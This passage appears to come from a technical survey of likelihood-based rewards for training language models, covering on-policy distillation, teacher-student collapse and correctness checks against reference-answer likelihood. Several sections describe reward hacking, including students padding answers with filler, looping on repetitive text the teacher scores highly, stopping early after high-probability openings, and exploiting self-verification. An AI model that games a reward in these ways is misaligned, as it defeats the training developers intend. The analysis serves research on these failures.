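Some recent methods use confidence only to supplement a correctness reward. *ETR* (2026) rewards reasoning in which entropy tends to fall from step to step, mainly to shorten the reasoning. Without the correctness reward, the reasoning stayed short but accuracy dropped substantially. *ERR+* (2026) finds that correct solutions have more and larger drops in entropy during the reasoning than incorrect ones. It adds up these drops, divides the sum by the logarithm of the length so that hard problems can still have long solutions, and adds the result to a correctness reward. The paper cautions that a drop in entropy does not show that a step is right.

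A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct, and that verdict served as the reward. Final accuracy was higher than with average log-probability as the reward. The verdicts became less reliable around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. The method depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

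## A teacher model's likelihood as the reward in distillation

In the experiments above, the model that supplied the likelihood was no better at the task than the policy. On-policy distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to score text that a weaker model, the student, has written.

### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the procedure. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token. The teacher then processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass and returns its own probability for each of those tokens. The reward for each token is

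r = log p_teacher − log p_student

and an ordinary policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +1.10. The average reward over the student's own text is minus the reverse KL divergence, so the best policy in theory is the teacher itself.

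The post gives the example of a question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

This update credits each token only with its own reward, so a token that leads to low rewards later gets no extra penalty. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact gradient for whole outputs, in which the rewards of later tokens also count. Thinking Machines Lab leaves out these later rewards because including them did not improve performance.

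Some developers compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student wrote. This takes more computation and may not help much. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens.

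### Use in large models

Li and colleagues name Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models whose developers use on-policy distillation. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds Kimi K3.

Developers of more recent models use it to combine specialists. They train several versions of a model for different kinds of task, then distil them into one student, sending each prompt to the relevant specialist for scoring. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. In Solar Open 2, reverse KL is the entire training objective. Motif 3 is distilled without correctness rewards, but six of its specialists had trained with GRPO, so their probabilities already reflect those earlier rewards.

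*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that a student recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The student started from a merger of the specialists' parameters and trained on prompts that the specialists solved but it did not. The student may not need to train on its own text, however. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that carefully tuned training on fixed outputs works as well for combining specialists, and that merging their parameters alone achieves most of the gain.

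### Qwen3's comparison with correctness rewards

The developers of Qwen3 compared distillation with reinforcement learning on correctness. Both runs began after the student had already trained on text written by a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab reprints the results:

| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
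| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. But its 1,800 hours presumably exclude the time spent training the teacher, which had already learned to solve such problems. In the reinforcement learning run, the model had to find good solutions without a teacher. The comparison is fair for a developer who already has a teacher, but it doesn't show that likelihood is a better reward than correctness when there is no teacher yet.

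In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, but this depended on the 70 steps already spent training the teacher.

The company also tried to replicate Qwen3's result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimated that reaching the same score with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether generating the teacher's answers is counted.

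The evidence for this saving is weaker than for the gain in accuracy. The company extrapolated from the trend, without running the longer fine-tuning, to estimate that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. It took the figure for reinforcement learning from the Qwen3 report instead of rerunning the training. It also replaced the planned teacher, Qwen3-32B, with Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better, but still calculated the compute for the larger model.

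Distillation can also restore abilities that a model has lost. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

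### The claim that reverse KL is "unhackable"

Reverse KL can be low even when the student writes very bad text. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable", unlike most reward models, because a low value always means a high probability of desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". This is true at zero, where the student writes the same texts as the teacher with the same frequencies, but training usually stops at a low value above zero.

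Suppose a student always writes the same answer, which soon falls into a loop. The teacher would almost never begin this way, so the first 20 tokens add 2 each to the KL divergence, or 40 in total. Once the loop is under way, the teacher predicts that it will continue, so each further token adds only 0.0004, the median value that Yu and colleagues measured in one such loop. For an answer of 8,000 tokens, the divergence is about 43, so the teacher would write this answer less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A student that writes sensible answers of 1,000 tokens, with a divergence of 0.1 per token, has a total of 100. The looping student therefore has the lower divergence, both in total and per token.

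### One student improves and another collapses

Cui and colleagues tested the reward in October 2026 on two pairs of models. In one pair the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model that served as the student. In the other pair Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model that had not yet learned to answer requests. Each student trained for 100 rounds of 256 outputs. These are the results on 90 competition problems from AIME 2024 to 2026:

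| | Accuracy | Outputs at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first student nearly matched its teacher. The second reached the length limit on almost every answer, although its teacher's answers averaged only about 3,100 tokens. *Correlated Proxies* counts a result as hacking only if it is worse than the starting model, and the second student's accuracy rose, so this would not qualify on accuracy alone. But the student had clearly not learned to write like its teacher, and the same teacher produced better results once Cui and colleagues changed the training.

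The loss and the reward settled smoothly in both runs, so the training curves did not reveal the collapse. The student that collapsed had learned its teacher's scores very well. Cui and colleagues took answers from each student before training, then measured how far training shifted the student's log-likelihood toward the tenth its teacher scored highest, relative to the tenth it scored lowest. The shift was 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the collapsed one.

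### Why the teacher gives repetition a high score

Some teachers' scores were faulty before training began. With JustRL as the teacher, higher-scoring answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, almost no answers were correct at any score, and the higher-scoring ones were longer and more repetitive. One answer in the top tenth consisted almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times. Two larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar fault.

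A teacher model can write well and still assign high likelihood to repetitive text because it rarely starts a loop in its own writing. Once a student has repeated a phrase many times, however, the most predictable continuation is the same phrase again.

Yu and colleagues measured how repetition affects the KL divergence between student and teacher. They took loops from student outputs, varied the number of repetitions, and scored the same following tokens each time. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher was given a student's loop to continue, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During distillation, the share of student outputs with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One output repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

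The problem can begin with mild padding. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu et al., 2026) describes a run in which the student first kept writing after it had effectively reached an answer, and the teacher still gave the filler high probabilities. Later the student produced repetitive text and malformed fragments in other languages, and the teacher gave many of those tokens high probabilities too.

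### Shortcuts through length

Averaging the reward over an output's tokens also gives the student an incentive to change the length of its answers. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can raise the average without improving the reasoning. After a wrong solution, the student can add filler that the teacher barely penalises, which brings a negative average closer to zero, much as padding raised the average log-probability when the reward was the model's own confidence.

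The student may also take the opposite shortcut by writing a standard opening that has a high probability under the teacher, such as "We are given the problem", and stopping before the harder steps lower the average. Wang and colleagues saw both failures with different pairs of models. In each case the average reward rose while accuracy fell.

A few tokens can also dominate an update because the reward has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it a probability of one in a billion, the reward is −18.4. In a run by Yu and colleagues, the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the total gradient. Wang and colleagues limited extreme values by cutting them off or compressing them on a logarithmic scale, and report that this removed the length shortcuts and improved accuracy.

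### Easier problems but no new ones

Even successful distillation may only make a student's existing abilities easier to use. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from the student before and after the successful training, and repeated this with a second successful teacher, DeepScaleR. The trained students did much better with one attempt, but their advantage shrank with more attempts.

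A few problems at first seemed solvable only after training. Cui and colleagues sampled another 768 answers to each from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. For each problem, they found either a valid solution by the original student or a flaw in the trained student's reasoning, so no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. Of the problems the original student could already solve, training raised the success rate on 90.6% with JustRL and 84.4% with DeepScaleR.

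Only the original student got extra attempts, as the paper acknowledges, so its count of 73 solvable problems before training, against 65 or 63 afterwards, exaggerates any loss. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different student and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both studies used small models and mathematics. For most practical purposes, a model can't solve a problem if it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, so making such a solution common would be a real improvement.

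Like other rewards, the teacher's likelihood gives a student nothing for a token it never writes, which explains much of this limit. Yu and colleagues looked at tokens that the teacher favoured but the student rarely used. The student's median probability for them was about 0.0002, and with four outputs per prompt, 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing. Comparing the full distributions does not solve the problem, because reverse KL still weights each token by the student's probability. When Yu and colleagues trained the student directly on the teacher's most probable tokens at such positions, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 18.3%.

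### Two remedies for the collapse

Cui and colleagues prevented most of the damage in the collapsed pair without changing the teacher. One remedy was to ignore every output that reached the length limit, so that training could not reinforce it. The student began to degenerate as before but then recovered. Its average accuracy on four competitions was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% without the change, even though only about a tenth of the outputs still contributed to training. With the two larger teachers, the gains were 2.6 and 0.5 points.

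The other remedy was to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers before distillation. Such a student rarely writes loops, so there are few for the teacher to reward, and the collapse never began. Final accuracy was 16.4%, but this student was also better at the start, so fine-tuning is not necessarily the better remedy.

### Choosing a better teacher

One could argue that a reward can be no better than the model it comes from, and that these failures show only that Qwen3-4B was a poor teacher for this student. Wang and colleagues take roughly this view. They measured whether a teacher gave higher average rewards to a student's correct answers than to its wrong ones, and found that this predicted how training would go.

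It is hard to recognise a good teacher beforehand because its own test scores are a poor guide. Wang and colleagues tried four teachers with the same student. The most accurate teacher gave the worst results, with the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 staying near 2%. The best results came from a smaller teacher that ranked second in accuracy.

Li and colleagues had a similar result with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the student from Cui and colleagues' successful run. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them, but it did not improve with a slightly more accurate teacher that had 7 billion parameters. The 7B teacher came from the same training process as the student, which may already have learned most of what it could teach. A version of the 7B model that had undergone further reinforcement learning was a much better teacher.

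A reverse experiment used JustRL-1.5B as the student. Training it toward the 7B model undid the gains it had made from reinforcement learning, even though the 7B model had higher test scores. The calculation with three outputs showed that a step toward a better teacher can temporarily lower a student's reward, but in this run the decline persisted.

A teacher can also fail even if it usually scores correct answers above wrong ones. The 7B teacher that failed scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL, which succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7B teacher's rewards for different tokens pushed the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

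Similarity of style may better explain why some runs succeed. In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's 16 most probable tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failing runs it hardly changed. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers raised the initial overlap and led to higher final accuracy. Using the prompt wording from the teacher's own training also helped.

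The reply is therefore correct, but it makes "unhackable" a much weaker claim than it seems. A developer still has to check how the teacher scores a particular student's text, as with any other reward model.

### Long outputs

A suitable teacher can become less reliable as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut student answers at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 0.02 higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to late collapses. With the longest limit, the problems started near the end of the answers and spread toward the start as training continued.

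Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that performance improved up to a limit of 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and fell at 39,000. The teacher's confidence declined as the student's text grew longer, but stayed much higher on the teacher's own text. When a teacher gives similar probabilities to all tokens, its part of the reward barely distinguishes between them. Liu and colleagues argue that the rest of the reward then reinforces the student's existing habits. But minimising the divergence from a nearly flat distribution should also flatten the student's distribution, which fits the high entropy that Li and colleagues saw near the end of long answers.

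Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a reward for tokens that make the teacher more confident about the next token. This raised a 7B student's average accuracy on mathematics and code by 2.57 points, and its accuracy on AIME 2026 by 4.92 points at a length of 39,000 tokens. The remedy could backfire with a student that tends to loop, because repetition also makes a teacher more confident.

### Uncertain teachers

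Sometimes a teacher is uncertain because several continuations are equally good. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token distributions of a distilled student and its teacher. The student was more certain, with entropy of at least 1.0 for only 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. Reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, which would preserve the teacher's variety, so the lost variety comes from limited capacity or incomplete training.

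In a small simulation with 80 possible tokens, Jin and colleagues also found that an uncertain teacher made training unstable. The student's most probable token changed 84 times on average, compared with 7 times with a confident teacher. Some of this instability may have occurred because the simulation let the student sample only its ten most probable tokens.

Their remedy is to add the forward KL divergence, from teacher to student, wherever the teacher's entropy is high. Forward KL is averaged over the teacher's distribution, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that the teacher gives high probability. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised Pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and by 5.1 points for one with 4 billion.

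### Using correctness to decide when to trust the teacher

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can test whether the teacher is rewarding the right outputs. The correctness reward can also be added to the teacher's reward, but the two can differ greatly in scale. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a run in which the gradient from the correctness reward was about 10,000 times as large as the gradient from the teacher's. The student wrote longer and longer answers, repeatedly rechecking the result, and its final reward was 0.072. Rescaling the teacher's signal and applying it only where it agreed with the correctness reward raised the final reward to 0.822. Here the teacher's likelihood discouraged repetition, the opposite of its effect in the collapsed run.

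Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, let the correctness check set the sign of the reward and the teacher set its size. Tokens in a correct answer can earn only positive rewards, and tokens in a wrong answer only negative ones. Where the teacher's reward has the other sign, the method replaces it with zero. For a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5:

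| Reward | Teacher gives it 0.8 | Teacher gives it 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| With the check, correct answer | +0.47 | 0 |
| With the check, wrong answer | 0 | −0.92 |

The method discards 40% to 50% of the tokens. On six mathematics benchmarks, it gave average scores of 49.1 for a 4B student and 22.8 for a 1.7B student, compared with 47.8 and 20.9 for ordinary distillation. Simply adding a correctness reward did not help, with averages of 47.7 and 20.5.

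Lin and colleagues also trained the 4B student on only the tokens that their method discards. The student then averaged 44.6, below ordinary distillation but above the untrained student's 42.0. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, and that the teacher's guidance has some value even where it conflicts with the check. But the method may do little to correct a repetitive loop. It removes the positive rewards from a wrong, repetitive answer, but the remaining penalties are close to zero because the student and teacher agree on nearly every token.

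*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to whole outputs. It keeps a correct answer only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong answer only if the teacher assigns it a lower one. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, the student averaged 46.9 on mathematics, code and instruction following, compared with 44.0 under ordinary distillation. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 53.7, compared with 50.9. But on the instruction-following test IFEval, the student scored 48.6 with the shorter limit, below the 52.1 it had scored before any distillation.

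A teacher might favour a first step from which it could reach the right answer but the student could not. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each of the teacher's suggestions by how much it changes the student's chance of success, estimated from the student's ordinary outputs. After a correct answer, the update reinforces the student's tokens, most strongly where the teacher also gives them a high probability, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. After a wrong answer, it does the reverse.

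With a 1.7B student, this method scored 2.4 points higher on AIME'24 than the best of the other methods tested, and 3.3 points higher on AMC, an easier competition. On code, it had the best accuracy on HumanEval with one attempt, but GRPO did better with ten attempts, and ordinary distillation did better on a benchmark covering seven programming languages.

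## Correctness checks against the likelihood of the reference answer

When a question has a known answer, a developer can train a policy with either a correctness check or the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward. Both rewards need the same data and work with the same models and algorithms, so comparing them is the closest researchers have come to a fair test of a task metric against likelihood.

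With either reward, the policy writes its reasoning and then gives a final answer. For the likelihood reward, the training program replaces that answer with the reference answer and computes the probability of each reference token.

### Six ways to score the same reasoning

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the policy gives to the n tokens of the reference answer, each computed after the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens. Researchers have turned these numbers into several rewards:

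| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness check | 1 if the policy's own answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ |
| JEPO | log of the average of p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ over all the attempts in a group |
| NOVER | Rank within the group by exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / (n · N)], lowest first |

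VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gives the same reward on average as an exact-match check. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, because the product reacts too strongly to a single token. In the paper's example, raising the first of the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, and it skips questions on which all attempts score about the same.

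Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed JEPO's group reward in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* because averaging several log-probabilities underestimates the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer. JEPO credits each attempt with the group's score minus the score the group would have without that attempt. *NOVER* (2025) ranks attempts by a form of perplexity whose formula includes a term N, equal to 1 plus the logarithm of the reasoning's length in tokens.

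A three-token answer shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the policy makes three attempts at a question. Attempt A has 100 tokens of reasoning, after which the reference tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Attempt B has 10 tokens, followed by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Attempt C has 400 tokens, followed by 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The last column gives the push on each attempt, which is its reward minus the average of the other two, or JEPO's version of that difference:

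| Reward | A | B | C | Push on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.01 | +0.69, −0.30, −0.39 |
| Mean token probability | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.40, −0.35, −0.05 |
| Log-probability | −0.32 | −2.75 | −4.82 | +3.47, −0.18, −3.28 |
| JEPO | – | – | – | +2.00, −0.32, −0.40 |
| NOVER, evenly spaced ranks | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.50, −0.50, 0 |

A correctness check would give these attempts a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.73, 0.06 and 0.01. After attempt C, the policy almost never gives the right answer, because it nearly always gets the first token wrong. But C has a higher mean token probability than B, because the other two tokens are easy to predict once the first is given. NOVER also ranks C second, because dividing by N favours long reasoning. Without that division, B would be ahead.

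Log-probability and plain probability rank the attempts in the same order but space them very differently. Log-probability penalizes C much more than B, while plain probability treats B and C almost alike. JEPO also treats them almost alike, because one good attempt is enough to give the group a high score.

### A matched trial on mathematics

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards, except for NOVER's, by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either about 7,000 problems from the MATH collection or about 39,000 from DeepScaleR, a larger collection with short answers. In the main runs, the policy made 32 attempts per problem, and they used RLOO to compute its updates from the rewards. The checker required an exact match and gave 100 points for a right answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.

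The researchers measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answers, where lower is better. These are averages over two runs with different random seeds:

| Training | Llama on MATH: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Qwen on DeepScaleR: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
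|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.1 |
| Correctness check | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 39.2% | 28.8% | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |

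With greedy decoding, the rewards were nearly tied. The largest gap between the correctness check and log-probability was for Llama on DeepScaleR, where log-probability led 32.4% to 28.6%. The paper says all the likelihood rewards beat the check in these runs, but log-probability was slightly behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four attempts per problem instead of 32, the check beat log-probability in three of the four combinations of model and data. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

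When answers were sampled, models trained on log-probability were about 7 to 13 points less accurate than models trained on the correctness check across the four combinations. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this gap to how the rewards treat unlikely answers. A policy that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 earns almost the same probability reward as one that gives it zero, but a much higher log-probability reward. Training on log-probability therefore teaches the policy to leave some probability for every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

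The same tendency produces low perplexity. For Qwen with DeepScaleR, training on the correctness check instead raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, while accuracy almost tripled. Each reward did best on the measure closest to what it trains. The correctness check and plain probability did best on sampled accuracy, and log-probability did best on perplexity. None of the rewards trains greedy accuracy directly, and they performed about equally on it. A developer who always uses the model's most probable answer therefore loses little accuracy by choosing log-probability.

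These results also weaken Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that using log-probability as a reward teaches a policy to give right answers after faulty reasoning, since greedy accuracy showed no sign of harm. However, the trial measured only final answers, so it could not show whether the reasoning supported them.

The likelihood runs also trained the policy to write each reference answer, whereas a correctness check reinforces only answers the policy itself wrote. The likelihood runs therefore got more information from each reference, and the trial cannot separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of scoring the reasoning differently.

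### Long answers make the reasoning disappear

Long answers were where likelihood rewards promised the most, because no simple checker can mark a proof or an essay. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models on about 50,000 theorem-and-proof pairs from the NuminaMath collection, and on about 50,000 general requests from a collection called Alpaca. They made four attempts per prompt and used no KL penalty. These are the results for Llama, with the length of its reasoning in tokens:

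| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Reasoning | Alpaca: perplexity | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs when the reward was plain probability, because the probability of a whole proof is too close to zero to provide a useful reward. On Alpaca, this reward worsened Llama's perplexity but improved Qwen's from 4.04 to 3.66. The other rewards lowered perplexity only to the level of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and did so by eliminating the reasoning. About five tokens of the measured length are formatting, so a policy with a length of nine tokens writes almost nothing before its answer, and training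 it on log-probability has become supervised fine-tuning.

The trial did not measure whether the long answers were good. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a reference proof, but a model can predict the wording of a proof without being able to write a valid one.

### Attempts to keep the reasoning

On mathematics with short answers, training on log-probability first shortened the model's reasoning, but its length then recovered. To find out why it shortened, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model reason about each of 100 questions 1,000 times. Among attempts at the same question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. For the proofs, the correlation was slightly positive when they pooled all the questions. But RLOO compares attempts at the same question, so training favours short reasoning.

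This does not explain why the reasoning never recovers for long answers. Forcing the model to keep reasoning did not help, as it should have if the reason were that training needs more time to find out which tokens help when there are many of them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a long answer, unlike a very short one, gives the model room to reason internally while it writes, so separate reasoning adds little.

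The researchers tried three remedies. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for every token below a minimum length (with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens) both kept the reasoning longer, but they made the model worse at predicting the reference answers. The third remedy addressed a weakness of the untrained model, which predicted an answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to predict reference answers after reasoning it had already written. In later training the reasoning settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

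Tang and colleagues had a better result with proofs, which JEPO eventually predicted better than supervised fine-tuning did. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that run was about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers after enough training, though with much more compute than short answers need. This evidence is also based on likelihood, and JEPO's updates for long answers heavily weight a supervised term that trains the model on the reference itself.

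The two studies also differ on dividing the log-probability by the length of the answer. Tang and colleagues warn that JEPO does not work well on proofs with this division, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it made little difference for ordinary log-probability. Both may be right, because with ordinary log-probability the division rescales the scores of all attempts at a question by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. JEPO averages probabilities across attempts before taking the logarithm, so dividing by length first changes how much the best attempt counts.

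On MATH, Tang and colleagues used larger Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a checker that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. Training with the checker gave higher accuracy on the training problems, but JEPO did about as well on the test problems. The researchers still recommend a good checker where one exists, because likelihood rewards only one way of writing the answer. JEPO had an advantage on a dataset where only some answers could be checked automatically, because training with the checker could not use the rest.

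### Comparisons with rules and trained checkers

The developers of likelihood rewards have mostly tested them on subjects beyond mathematics, where checking is harder. Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields, keeping only those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with a trained checker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges whether two answers are equivalent:

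| Model size | MMLU-Pro: trained checker | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: trained checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | 65.9% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

Both benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the comparison does not depend on a checker to grade the answers. VeriFree scored slightly higher in five of the six cases and did not need the extra model. But the checker-based reward also penalized bad formatting and answers much longer or shorter than the reference, so the comparison was not purely between the two scores.

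Accepting only one wording seems to do little harm when answers are short. Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each problem in a mathematics set and used VeriFree to train on all of them, but accuracy improved only slightly.

Yu and colleagues tested RLPR on about 77,000 questions without mathematics and did not restrict the length of the answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6 with RLPR, 52.6 with a rule-based checker and 49.4 with VeriFree, which the researchers had rerun themselves. A model that other researchers had trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker scored 52.0. RLPR's lead over the rules was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3 to 38.5. Removing parts of RLPR shows where its lead comes from. These are the results for Qwen on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to scientific problems, and Minerva, a mathematics benchmark:

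| Training | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| RLPR without subtracting the score for no reasoning | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| RLPR without skipping questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| RLPR with the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Without either of its two additions, RLPR performs about as well as the rules, so the mean token probability alone does not explain its advantage. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer left the model worse than before training. Plain probability did well in the trial by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, but the answers in that trial were short.

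Rule-based checkers are less accurate outside mathematics because they reject correct answers with unexpected wording. Yu and colleagues had people mark eight answers to each of 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones. The rule-based checker ranked a right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time in mathematics, counting ties as half, but only 61% of the time on general questions. For the trained checker, the figures were 92% and 69%. The mean token probability of the reference answer did better than the trained checker on both sets, even when computed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

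Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, ran a more tightly matched comparison, using GRPO to train the same model on the same 21,204 examples, once with a correctness check as the reward and once with log-probability. As in the trial by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the two rewards were about equal on mathematics. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 28.76% before training to 31.48% with the check and 31.49% with log-probability. Log-probability did better on each of four general benchmarks, averaging 36.37% against 34.56% for the check.

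*NOVER* compared its ranking reward with supervised fine-tuning on seven datasets that included storytelling, translation and questions about emotions. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 31.1% before training, 38.9% after fine-tuning and 47.3% with NOVER. Fine-tuning did better on another dataset, where the 7B model scored 29.7% after fine-tuning and 23.4% with NOVER. Some questions in that dataset rested on a false premise, such as asking for a person's opinion of a film when that person had missed the conversation about it. The policy hardly ever declined to answer such questions by itself, so the reward had almost no refusals to reinforce.

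### Exploiting the likelihood of the reference answer

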